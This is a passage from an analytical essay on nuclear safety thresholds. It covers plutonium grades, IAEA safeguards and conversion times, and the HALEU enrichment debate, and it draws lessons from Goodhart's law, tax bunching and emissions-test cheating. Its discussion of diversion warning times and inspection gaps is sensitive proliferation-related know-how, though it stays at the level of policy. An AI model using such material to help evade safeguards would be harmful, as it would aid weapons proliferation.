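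The official argument was based on how operators normally run light-water reactors, but North Korea could have run them differently. To do so, it would have had to shut down a large power station despite being short of electricity. Foreign satellites could have seen the shutdown, which would have made misuse harder to hide but would not have prevented it. The US government's own finding that impure plutonium can also be used in weapons weakened the argument further.

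The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* still calls the promised reactors "proliferation-resistant". Victor Gilinsky, the former nuclear regulator who had attacked the purity argument in the 1970s, was sceptical of that phrase. In the Nautilus Institute's *Assessing the Agreed Framework* (1997), he pointed out that just one of the new reactors could produce roughly as much plutonium as North Korea's entire existing programme. He also thought the deal made it hard for the United States to object "with a straight face" when Russia sold similar reactors to Iran.

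Howard Diamond, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, defended the agreement mainly on other grounds. North Korea had stopped making plutonium and closed its reprocessing plant before the United States spent anything on the fuel oil it had promised. North Korea would not receive the essential nuclear parts until the IAEA was satisfied that the country had accounted for its past activities. Gilinsky doubted that the United States would hold to this condition halfway through construction, and wanted North Korea to dismantle its old plants step by step as the new ones were built.

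Their disagreement was therefore mostly about whether North Korea would keep its promises and what would happen if it did not. *Strategic Implications of the U.S.-DPRK Framework Agreement* similarly reports that most US critics focused on the country's unreliability or the project's cost. Diamond's argument was stronger for the freeze, when North Korea had no light-water reactor to misuse. Gilinsky's concern would have become more important once the new stations were running.

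The consortium never finished its light-water reactors, but North Korea built a smaller one of its own at Yongbyon. By the end of 2023 it was releasing warm water, which suggested that a chain reaction had begun. Grossi said that the reactor, "like any nuclear reactor, can produce plutonium" (Nuclear News, *IAEA director general*, 2024). Without going inside, the IAEA could not confirm whether it was fully operating. In April 2026 Grossi reported increased activity at both this reactor and the reprocessing unit (Euronews, 2026). North Korea can separate plutonium itself, so the light-water design offers less protection there than in a country that has to send its used fuel abroad.

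### China's new breeder reactors

China has built two CFR-600 fast breeder reactors at Xiapu, on its south-eastern coast. It says their purpose is to develop a closed fuel cycle, in which reprocessing plants recover plutonium from used fuel so that power stations can use it again. World Nuclear News' *Russia stresses long-term nature of nuclear cooperation with China* describes the first unit as part of that plan.

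Breeder reactors weaken the usual link between cheap electricity and impure plutonium. Much of their new plutonium can form in uranium placed around the core, where it is exposed to fewer neutrons and stays purer. An operator could therefore obtain weapons-grade plutonium while running the plant for power, without the sacrifice that Palmer complained about in 1958.

The US Department of Defense said in December 2025 that the two reactors "will reestablish China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium", as quoted in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026). Some American officials have gone beyond this claim about ability. The Japan Times (2023) reported an intelligence forecast that the first unit would produce such plutonium and could help China build many more warheads. The article also quotes Pavel Podvig, a specialist in nuclear arsenals, who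 thought it "entirely possible" that the programme was purely civilian.

In *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, Rust argues in detail against the military interpretation. China has planned fast reactors since the 1960s and began working on them with Russia in 1992, long before American intelligence discovered its new missile silos. Breeders are also technically complex, and China has more efficient ways to make weapons-grade plutonium. This history is good evidence that energy policy alone could explain the reactors, but weaker evidence about what a future Chinese government might do with them.

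Russia's export rules are a further obstacle to military use. They forbid any military use of the fuel Russia supplied for the first unit, or of materials made from it, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russian laws prohibit military use of HEU supplied to China* (2024). China would have to break its commitment to these terms, or Russia would have to waive them. Zhang (2026), in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*, reports that China may use its own fuel for later loads. The restriction on Russian fuel would not cover those loads, though it might still apply because the reactors use Russian technology.

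China's military need for plutonium from Xiapu is also uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* notes that outsiders do not know how much weapons plutonium China already has or how many warheads it will build. If the existing stock is large enough, China has less reason to use Xiapu.

Even the reactors' operating status has been hard to establish. Zhang writes that the first unit began trial operation as early as June 2023 and was supplying the grid by early 2024, yet the Pentagon thought in December 2025 that it was probably still being tested. According to Zhang's Chinese sources, the second unit probably started in autumn 2026, without an official announcement. Thermal images from October are consistent with this, but the two units share a cooling-water outlet, so the temperature alone cannot show which one is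 running.

China could settle some of these questions by opening its records, but in 2017 it stopped voluntarily reporting on its civil plutonium to the IAEA. Rust thinks this deserves scrutiny but may reflect a general change in attitude to secrecy. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that countries should disclose nuclear information voluntarily and according to their own circumstances.

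## What nuclear safeguards count instead of grade

China could stop reporting its civil plutonium because the reporting was voluntary. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States decide which of their nuclear sites to offer for inspection. All five had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The treaty's other members must accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

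The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, so a government cannot leave out a power station on the grounds that its plutonium is impure. India could keep eight power reactors off its list of safeguarded facilities because it never joined the treaty. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors made more than 3,000 checks that year at over 1,300 sites.

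### A single category for plutonium

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) sorts uranium into four types by enrichment, the share of uranium-235, but puts all plutonium into one type. It classes almost all plutonium, whether separated or still inside used fuel, as "direct use" material, meaning that a state could make explosives from it without first enriching it or putting it through a reactor.

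The agency also ignores plutonium's grade when it measures material in effective kilograms, a unit it uses, for example, to decide whether a site holds enough material to count as a nuclear facility. For plutonium, this is simply the weight in kilograms. A kilogram from a power station counts the same as a kilogram from a weapons reactor, and refueling a reactor early changes the plutonium's grade without changing what each kilogram counts for. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the agency multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment. A kilogram of uranium at 5 percent counts as 0.0025 effective kilograms (0.05 × 0.05), while a kilogram at 20 percent counts as 0.04, sixteen times as much.

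The one exception is plutonium with more than 80 percent plutonium-238, an isotope that the US Department of Energy considers too hot for a stable weapon when nearly pure. Space agencies use it as a heat source in spacecraft. The 80 percent figure is a convention, but very little plutonium has a plutonium-238 content close to it.

Reactor owners can't escape safeguards by changing when they refuel, because no ordinary refuelling schedule would bring plutonium-238 anywhere near 80 percent of the plutonium. In the used fuel of a typical light-water reactor, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 make up about 78 percent of the plutonium, so plutonium-238 can be at most about 22 percent. An owner could try to reach 80 percent by mixing in plutonium-238, but would need roughly four times as much of it as ordinary plutonium, and the mixture would be too hot to be much use in a bomb. The only way to meet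 the condition is to remove the hazard, as with the limit on lead in children's products.

A government has to request the exemption. According to the US NRC's regulation *Exemption from IAEA safeguards*, it applies only up to set quantities. If the owner wants to process or store the exempt material together with other plutonium, safeguards apply to it again.

### What inspectors check

Inspectors start with the operator's records. Reactor fuel comes in bundles of sealed rods called assemblies, which inspectors can count, identify and check against those records. They also take measurements, because an operator could replace a missing assembly with a dummy. Between visits, cameras record what happens around the fuel, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container or equipment. Seals are hard to break and replace without leaving evidence, though they do not keep anyone out.

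The IAEA has separate inspection approaches for light-water reactors, reactors that refuel while running, and fast breeders. A seal on a closed light-water reactor can show that nobody has opened it to change the fuel since the last visit. At reactors that refuel while running, inspectors rely more on instruments that detect and count the fuel as it comes out.

With these checks, the agency does not have to work out why an operator refuelled early. If a fuel rod leaks, for example, the operator may remove the assembly after a short time in the reactor. The plutonium inside may be unusually pure, but it goes into the accounts like any other plutonium, and inspectors follow the assembly to the storage pond. They would be concerned if the assembly left the pond without explanation, whatever the grade of its plutonium.

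Governments must also tell the agency how their plants work. They submit preliminary details as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility, and update them when they plan a relevant modification or a significant change to its operation. Inspectors then visit to check that the plant matches its description. A country under full safeguards that wanted to adapt its power stations as Britain did in 1958 would have to report the plan. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* (2014) advises designers on how to provide for safeguards before construction, which is easier than fitting cameras and seals into a finished plant.

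Accounts cannot reveal material that a government has left out of them. After inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear activities in some countries with full agreements, the agency drew up an additional protocol in 1997. Countries that accept the protocol give the agency more information and wider access. The agency now also analyses each country's nuclear industry as a whole for technically plausible routes to weapons material, without judging whether the government intends to follow any of them.

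### Warning time

How often inspectors need to visit depends partly on how quickly a government could use the material. For each kind of material, the agency estimates a "conversion time," which is how long it would take to turn it into metal parts for a weapon.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Separated plutonium in pure compounds or in unused fuel | 1 to 3 weeks |
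| Plutonium in used fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly. They help the agency plan inspections but would be poor forecasts of how soon a particular country could have a bomb.

The table does not include grade. Reprocessing reduces the estimate from months to weeks because it removes the intensely radioactive waste that makes used fuel hard to handle. Once a country has separated its plutonium, other governments have much less time to respond if it decides to build weapons.

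The margin can be thin even when inspections run on schedule. In a July 2025 letter to Iran, the IAEA said it aimed to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of high-enriched uranium within one month (described in IAEA, 2025). The agency estimates that a well-prepared country could convert such uranium for use in a bomb in one to three weeks. Inspections still deter governments, because even a well-prepared one would risk discovery before it had a usable weapon, but they cannot guarantee detection in time.

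Inspectors who cannot get in cannot rule out diversion, as Iran also shows. According to a statement by the IAEA (2026), the agency stopped all its field checks there in February 2026 because of the military conflict. It inspected the Bushehr power station in about early June, but none of Iran's other declared nuclear facilities during the reporting period. According to a report by the IAEA (2026), it had warned Iran in January that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

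The agency's inability to reach a conclusion shows other governments that they have lost an assurance they used to have, but it is not evidence that Iran diverted anything. Governments could never have learned of this loss from a label such as "reactor-grade". Inspectors cannot force their way into a site, so other governments have to decide what to do next.

### Reprocessing plants and supplier consent

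Inspectors have a harder job at a reprocessing plant than at a reactor. The plant chops up and dissolves the fuel, so inspectors cannot count assemblies and must measure plutonium in liquids and powders. Some plutonium stays in pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate the amount. Small errors add up at a large plant, and a slow theft could be hard to distinguish from them.

Reprocessing therefore makes the plutonium harder to track just when the warning time shrinks. This is a strong reason to limit how many countries have reprocessing plants, as well as to inspect the plants that exist.

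In 1975 the United States brought together a group of countries in London that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which publishes export guidelines for its members. The guidelines call for special controls on sensitive exports, including reprocessing plants. Members normally sell enrichment or reprocessing technology only to buyers with full safeguards and an additional protocol. The group can't punish a member that ignores its guidelines, and export controls can't stop a country from developing the technology itself.

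The United States also exercises control through its nuclear trade agreements. Under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, a country that receives certain American nuclear technology must get American consent before it reprocesses fuel supplied under the agreement or produced with that technology. The rule depends on where the fuel and technology came from, which a reactor owner cannot change by refuelling early.

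### South Korea's request

South Korea gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 1972 agreement with the United States, and has spent years seeking permission for both. A new agreement in 2015 set up a joint commission to consider the options. IPFM's *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* notes that this agreement does not forbid South Korea to develop either technology, but restricts what it can do with American materials and technology. American policy was still to refuse permission. On 13 November 2025, the White House said in a fact sheet that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

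The South Korean government says it needs reprocessing to manage waste from its power stations. It also wants to be able to supply enriched fuel for the reactors it builds, including exports, which it says would benefit its American business partners too. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) also argues from fairness, since the United States had shown it was willing to let Saudi Arabia pursue enrichment.

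The main objection is that the same plants could make material for weapons. Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, reports an active debate in South Korea about whether the country needs its own nuclear weapons. President Lee Jae-myung is not calling for them, but his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, suggested they might become necessary to deter North Korea. South Korea also has missiles powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead. Even if it built a reprocessing plant for peaceful reasons, a later government could inherit a stock of separated plutonium and be able to build a bomb much faster.

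Ross Matzkin-Bridger, who works on nuclear security and on expanding nuclear power, also disputes the civil case. He argues that reprocessing creates more radioactive waste that still needs permanent burial, and that France recycles only about 1 percent of what it recovers. Japan's reprocessing plant has been delayed 27 times since construction began in 1993. He writes that every form of reprocessing produces weapons-usable material, including pyroprocessing, a method that South Korea and the United States have studied together. His evidence seriously weakens the waste argument for reprocessing, but it does much less to weaken the case for enrichment, which would let a country that exports reactors supply their fuel.

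The two governments discussed enrichment and reprocessing in early June 2026. In September they were still discussing how to revise their agreement, according to The Korea Times' *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (2026). If they agree, the United States could still attach limits, and could demand its materials and equipment back if South Korea used them for weapons. Davenport thinks such a demand would be hard to enforce and might come too late.

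Davenport (2026), in *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, reports that the navy would use domestically produced low-enriched uranium, and that South Korean officials want a separate agreement for it because the existing one covers only civil use. The standard safeguards agreement lets a country withdraw uranium from inspection while it is powering a submarine, on terms the country must negotiate with the IAEA. South Korea has promised to develop suitable checks with the agency, but they will depend on those negotiations.

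Consent can change when the politics behind it changes. American governments of both parties discouraged reprocessing in South Korea for decades, until a president changed course after one summit. A day after the agreement with Saudi Arabia was signed in 2026, President Trump put it in doubt by saying its fate would depend on whether the kingdom recognised Israel, a condition unrelated to how well anyone could monitor Saudi nuclear material.

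### America's surplus plutonium

The United States is also reconsidering what to do with its own separated plutonium. It had been diluting plutonium it no longer needed for defence and burying it in New Mexico. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to make the plutonium available as reactor fuel.

The Department of Energy invited applications for the plutonium in October 2025. Wilkins (2025), in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*, describes the material as weapons-grade. In 2026 the department chose five companies to negotiate for nearly 20 tonnes of plutonium, and negotiations began on 27 May. The Department of Energy (2026) argues that the plan could turn an expensive liability into a source of energy, increase the domestic fuel supply and attract private investment. The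 companies would pay to build, run and dismantle the processing facilities.

Critics doubt the economics and security of the plan. Kovac (2026) points out in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* that the United States has no operating reactors built to use plutonium fuel. Daniel Speyer, a professor at New York University, is not convinced that energy start-ups could store the material properly. Scott Roecker of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the American government has probably spent billions of dollars removing separated plutonium and high-enriched uranium from other countries. The plan would send plutonium to more sites at home.

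Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said he would worry less if he could trust the federal government to impose the right standards. The department promises legally binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight, and requires each company to submit a detailed security plan. It did not say in its announcement who would carry out the oversight. The United States is one of the five countries that choose what to offer for inspection, so the IAEA would have a role only if the government included these sites.

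Using the plutonium in a reactor would improve security because whatever remained would be inside highly radioactive used fuel, from which a thief or a government would need far longer to recover it. The plutonium would also become less pure, but the department's 1997 assessment rejected impurity as a barrier to weapons use. The security risks would begin with the first delivery, because the companies would have to store, move and process separated plutonium until the fuel went into a reactor. No reactor is ready to take it yet, and the energy benefits are uncertain and years away.

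### The 20 percent line for uranium

Inspectors still use a purity line for uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and most power reactors today use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent. The IAEA classes uranium at 20 percent or more as high-enriched and treats it as direct-use material. Below that level, it assumes a country would have to enrich the uranium further before making a weapon, which is why the conversion time is longer.

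An operator can control this number too. A country that produces low-enriched uranium for submarine fuel could use the same technology to make weapons-grade uranium, which has more than 90 percent uranium-235. The 20 percent line gives little protection by itself, so inspectors have to monitor the enrichment plants as well as sample what they produce.

Designers of many new reactors want to use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), usually defined as uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. In June 2024 five specialists argued in *Science* that the present limit is too lenient for it. They included Lyman and Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) summarises their conclusion that HALEU enriched above about 12 percent could be used directly in a weapon,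 and that many of the proposed reactors could contain enough of it to make one.

The five specialists warned that if HALEU became a standard fuel without suitable restrictions, countries that had it could be "only days away from a bomb". The IAEA estimates 3 to 12 months for all uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. If the specialists are right, that estimate is far too long for material near the top of the range. They proposed limiting power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent enrichment, or guarding more highly enriched fuel as closely as plutonium.

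The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional association, rejected this in an open letter. It pointed out that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and credited existing safeguards. It also argued that just because a material could theoretically sustain an explosive chain reaction does not mean anyone could make a working weapon from it, and said that for some fuels this would be impossible. It said any change to the line should be made internationally rather than by the United States alone.

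The safety record is reassuring about safeguards, but it cannot show whether 20 percent is the right threshold. Commercial use of HALEU has been small so far, but two planned American demonstration plants would each need several tonnes. The society's technical objection is more relevant because it concerns what someone could do with the fuel. Outsiders cannot settle that from public calculations, and the society itself deferred to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

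In a January 2025 reply (NNSA, 2025), the NNSA's head, Jill Hruby, wrote that enrichment matters alongside reactor type and the quantity and form of the fuel. She did not endorse a new limit, but said the agency was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) traces this announcement to the *Science* article. Hruby added that the government's HALEU studies are largely classified, so the public may have to accept an official conclusion without seeing the evidence, as it did with plutonium.

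Many reactor designers have already adapted to the 20 percent enrichment limit by choosing fuel just below it. They have good engineering reasons to want higher enrichment, but the rules make it much easier to stop at 19.75 percent than at 21. If the limit is in the wrong place, it has encouraged designers to choose the riskiest fuel that still counts as low-enriched.

Meanwhile, the HALEU market is growing. The NNSA's nonproliferation office dilutes surplus high-enriched uranium to HALEU for industry (*DNN Sentinel*, 2026). This makes the uranium less suitable for weapons, but perhaps by less than the change of category suggests. The GAO warns that supply may still fall short of near-term demand. In November 2026 the reactor company Oklo (2026) announced firm contracts for enough HALEU to run up to five of its power plants for several years, with deliveries starting in 2029. A stricter limit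 would become more expensive as more companies built reactors and signed contracts based on the present one.

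## Tests for a threshold whose measure the operator controls

Reactor designers who choose uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, just under the 20 percent line, are behaving much like businesses that keep their sales just below a tax limit. They have picked a number partly because of where a rule begins. That alone does not make the rule a bad one. Plutonium grades failed as a safety barrier because several weaknesses coincided, and five questions drawn from that history can help to find similar weaknesses in other thresholds:

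1. Does the hazard differ across the line (validity)?
2. Can the operator set the measured value (operator control)?
3. What does it cost the operator to change the value?
4. Would outsiders see the change?
5. How long would outsiders have between the change and the harm (warning time)?

A threshold that fails the validity test gives little protection, however well it does on the other tests. If the hazard does differ across the line, the importance of the operator's control depends on how much it costs to change the measure, how visible the change is, and how much warning outsiders would have. A cheap and easy change may be tolerable if outsiders would notice it at once and have a year to respond, but it is much more worrying if the harm could follow within days.

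A cost deters the operator only if the operator bears it. At Hinkley Point, the expense of early refuelling would not have deterred the electricity board, because the government had promised compensation. The amount of warning needed also depends on how quickly others can respond, so a month's notice is of little use to a government that needs two months to agree on a response.

### Goodhart's law

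A central bank may find that two economic quantities have always moved together and try to steer one by controlling the other. Banks and borrowers then change their behaviour, and the old relationship may break down. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reports his original claim that a statistical pattern tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

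Most people know Goodhart's law in a later form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin and credits Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. It is more sweeping than the original. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England, could hardly have opposed targets in general.

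*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises several ways a measure can fail, as distinguished by Manheim and Garrabrant. Two are especially relevant to safety thresholds. In the "causal" version, the proxy was correlated with the goal but did not cause it, so changing the proxy may achieve nothing. In the "adversarial" version, somebody games the proxy.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is merely useless, and strong when it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the gaps between the measure and the true goal are distributed. If very large gaps are fairly common, the best scores may come mostly from cases where the measure is badly wrong, and chasing them can be counterproductive. A threshold usually creates less pressure than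 a contest for the best score, because an operator can stop once it meets the limit.

In European car ratings, the proxy changed while the hazard stayed much the same. Before 2007 the European Union (EU) had no binding limits on cars' carbon emissions, although laboratories already measured fuel consumption for the labels shown to buyers. The EU then announced a standard based on the laboratory figure, and began to enforce it in 2012. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the laboratory ratings with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers bought over twelve years.

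The gap between the two was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, then widened sharply, averaging more than 50 percent for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65 percent of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their fuel, so they may have driven differently from other people. That could affect the size of the gap, but it does not easily explain why it grew when the rules changed.

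Carmakers paid the laboratories that tested their cars, and the rules did not expressly forbid them to submit modified cars. They could tape over the seams, remove the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres, which improved the result without helping buyers. Reynaert and Sallee also found that buyers may have gained overall, because gaming the test was cheaper for carmakers than building more efficient cars, and some of the saving reached customers as lower prices. The harm was to the environment, so customer complaints would have been a poor way to discover the problem.

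The opposite failure occurs when the hazard changes without changing the proxy. Reprocessing, for example, shortens the warning time but leaves the plutonium's grade the same, so someone who tracked only the grade would miss the change. Goodhart's law does not describe this case, because it can happen without anyone putting pressure on the measure. Stricter testing would have helped with the cars, but a stricter test of grade would not detect reprocessing, so inspectors have to record it separately.

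### Bunching under a line

When a rule applies only at or above a threshold, the regulated parties often cluster just below it. Economists call this bunching. To look for it under a rule based on firm size, they plot the number of firms of each size, fit a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, and compare that curve with the actual counts near it. An excess of firms just below the threshold and a shortage just above it suggest that firms are adjusting their numbers because of the rule.

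In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) applied this method to a Spanish revenue threshold. A special unit of the tax authority monitors companies that report more than €6 million in annual revenue, and it has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority. The threshold closely resembles a safety rule because companies above it face more scrutiny but the same tax rates and procedures. The data covered 1995 to 2007, when the threshold did not change, and included more than 80 percent of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million.

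Many companies reported revenue just under €6 million. Companies reduced their reported revenue by about €94,000 on average, or 1.6 percent, but this average includes companies that made no reduction. Those that did reduce it did so by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez then checked whether companies had really sold less. If the companies just below the line had only held back production, they should have spent less on both materials and wages, relative to revenue, than those just above it. They did report lower wages, but higher spending on materials. Inflating material costs and hiding wages are both ways to evade tax, so at least part of the bunching was probably false reporting.

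The response was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops, restaurants and hotels. Sales between businesses leave records with both parties, which an auditor can check. Companies therefore tried hardest to avoid scrutiny where it would have been most effective. A regulator who sees operators bunching just below a threshold should not assume that they have little to hide.

On their tax returns, unusually many French companies report 49 employees, just below the size at which they must set up a works council, share profits with staff and meet other obligations. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the returns with payroll records, in which the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that under-reported their workforce rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent around the 50-employee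 line, and many of them declared exactly 49. Several economists had taken the spike as a sign that companies were refusing to grow, and one estimate put the cost of the rules at 3.4 percent of national income.

The false figure affected whether companies had works councils. The share with an active council, or trying to elect one, rose from around 25 percent to 60 percent once the declared workforce passed 49. Unions and employees often had no other public figure to go by. Companies faced heavy fines for errors in payroll records but no tax penalty for reporting the wrong number of workers on the tax return, which probably explains why the payroll figures were more accurate. A regulator can sometimes get a more reliable number from a record that the operator has another reason to keep accurate.

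Bunching in Britain seems to involve more real change. British businesses must register for value-added tax (VAT), a tax on sales, once their annual turnover passes a threshold, which was £85,000 in 2021/22. *The VAT cliff edge* reports that 21,752 businesses had turnover in the £1,000 band just below the threshold that year, compared with 10,096 in the band just above.

*Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (Liu, Lockwood and Tam, 2024) found that companies' annual growth slows by up to two or three percentage points near the VAT threshold, from an average of 7 percent. Their costs slow as well, which suggests that they really are doing less business. In a survey for the tax authority, 20 percent of unregistered businesses near the threshold admitted acting to stay below it. Some had closed for a time, stopped advertising, turned down work or split the business in two.

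A measured value can also move closer to a threshold without any decision by the operator. Britain froze its VAT threshold in cash terms while inflation raised prices, so the turnover of a shop selling the same goods each year rose towards it. *The impact of the frozen VAT registration threshold* (2023), by Britain's budget watchdog, the OBR, forecast that the number of firms holding their turnover just below the threshold would rise from 23,000 to 44,000 during the freeze. The government has since raised the threshold to £90,000.

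Many operators do not avoid a threshold even when they could, and they may accept a rule willingly if it benefits them. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues found in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* that 43 percent of British companies below the threshold had registered for VAT anyway. Registration lets a company reclaim the tax on its purchases, and registered customers can reclaim the tax it charges them.

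These studies could detect bunching because they used records from thousands of firms. If only a dozen operators are near a threshold, a regulator cannot plot a useful distribution and has to find out how each operator arrived at its number.

### When it pays to shrink a project

A hypothetical company plans a warehouse with 12,000 square metres of floor space in a country where stricter fire rules apply above 10,000 square metres. The company can build the warehouse as planned and comply with the stricter rules, or cut 2,000 square metres and avoid them.

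If each square metre would earn £100 in profit over the life of the building, shrinking the warehouse costs the company £200,000. If compliance costs £300,000, the company is £100,000 better off with the smaller building. If compliance costs only £150,000, the company makes more money by building the full warehouse and complying. The table varies both costs.

| Profit lost by shrinking | Compliance costs £150,000 | Compliance costs £300,000 | Compliance costs £600,000 |
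|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 (£50 per square metre) | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| £200,000 (£100 per square metre) | Complies | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| £500,000 (£250 per square metre) | Complies | Complies | Shrinks |

The company shrinks the project when the lost profit is less than the cost of compliance, or *v* × *E* < *C*, where *v* is the profit per square metre, *E* is the planned excess over the line and *C* is the cost of compliance. With a profit of £100 per square metre and a compliance cost of £300,000, the two options are equally profitable at an excess of 3,000 square metres. A company planning a warehouse between 10,000 and 13,000 square metres would do better to stop at 10,000, while one planning 16,000 would build it and comply.

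On paper, this leaves no warehouses between 10,000 and 13,000 square metres. Real operators are less consistent. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied tax records from Pakistan, where some people could have kept more money by earning slightly less. Many taxpayers had incomes clustered just below the cut-offs, but most of those in the ranges where earning less would have paid off did not respond. People may not know about a cut-off, or may find it too much trouble to change their plans.

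So far, the smaller warehouse has also been a smaller fire risk, because it holds fewer goods. Now suppose the company can spend £60,000 on taller shelves and store everything in 10,000 square metres. In every column of the table, this is cheaper than complying. The company gets under the line and gives up only the price of the shelves, but the warehouse holds just as many goods that could burn. A line that worked reasonably well when operators had to give something up may fail once they find a cheap substitute for whatever it measures.

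Lowering the cost of compliance would persuade more companies to build at full size and follow the rules. British businesses can use a simplified form of VAT with less paperwork, and Liu, Lockwood and Tam found that companies that later registered for it had slowed their growth less as they approached the threshold. The regulator could also phase in the fire rules as buildings get larger, so that one extra square metre never costs £300,000. Neither change would deal with the taller shelves, because the regulator still wouldn't be measuring what is in the warehouse.

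The company could also build 12,000 square metres and declare 10,000. If the fine is £1 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the expected penalty is £100,000. A company that cared only about money would find lying cheaper than either shrinking the building or paying £300,000 to comply. At a 40 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty rises to £400,000, and paying to comply is cheaper than lying. In Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez's model of tax evasion, the chance of detection depends on the auditors' effort multiplied by how well they can trace what a firm has hidden, so neither auditors nor records achieve much without the other.

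### Lawful design and false measurement

American arrow makers once faced a tax on arrow shafts 18 inches or longer, so they made arrows 17.9 inches long. *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) collects this and similar cases. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back soon appeared on the market.

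Nobody lied about these products, and an inspector who measured the arrows would have found them to be 17.9 inches long. Gillitzer and colleagues argue that such lines are unavoidable because a tax authority cannot set a separate rate for every product. If lawmakers dislike the result, they can move the line or measure something else, but they have no grounds to punish the manufacturer.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests, according to the Justice Department's 2017 announcement, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty & Pay $4.3 Billion*. The test results therefore did not show how the cars behaved on the road. Prosecutors also charged the company with lying to regulators and destroying documents.

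Volkswagen would have defeated the emissions limit even if it had been set in exactly the right place, so moving it would have been the wrong response. Regulators needed independent measurements of cars in ordinary use, and penalties large enough to deter cheating. No amount of checking would have helped with the arrows. Both kinds of avoidance change the proxy and leave the hazard in place, but false measurement is mainly a problem of visibility, whereas lawful design raises the questions of validity and operator control.

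Cases in between are harder to judge. The carmakers that taped over seams exploited loose test rules, and the car they tested was not quite the car they sold. Courts have also had to decide what counts as a cheating device. Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* reports that a London court mostly found in favour of Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan in 2026, although limited breaches and possible compensation were still under review. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* (2026), fraud trials over the Volkswagen scandal were continuing in Germany in November 2026, and it was still unsettled who was responsible. Rule writers can avoid some of these disputes by specifying how a test must be done, who does it and which version of the product is tested.

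### Three nuclear thresholds compared

The three nuclear thresholds score quite differently on the five questions. In the table below, "strong" means the answer makes the threshold more trustworthy, so a threshold scores "strong" on operator control if the operator has little control. The warning times are the IAEA's conversion times, which assume a fully prepared country.

The scores should not be added up, because the high cost of changing a plutonium grade cannot make up for the grade's lack of validity. The 20 percent enrichment line for uranium is the hardest to score. Specialists disagree about where the hazard begins, and the owner of an enrichment plant has far more control over the enrichment level than a power company that buys its fuel.

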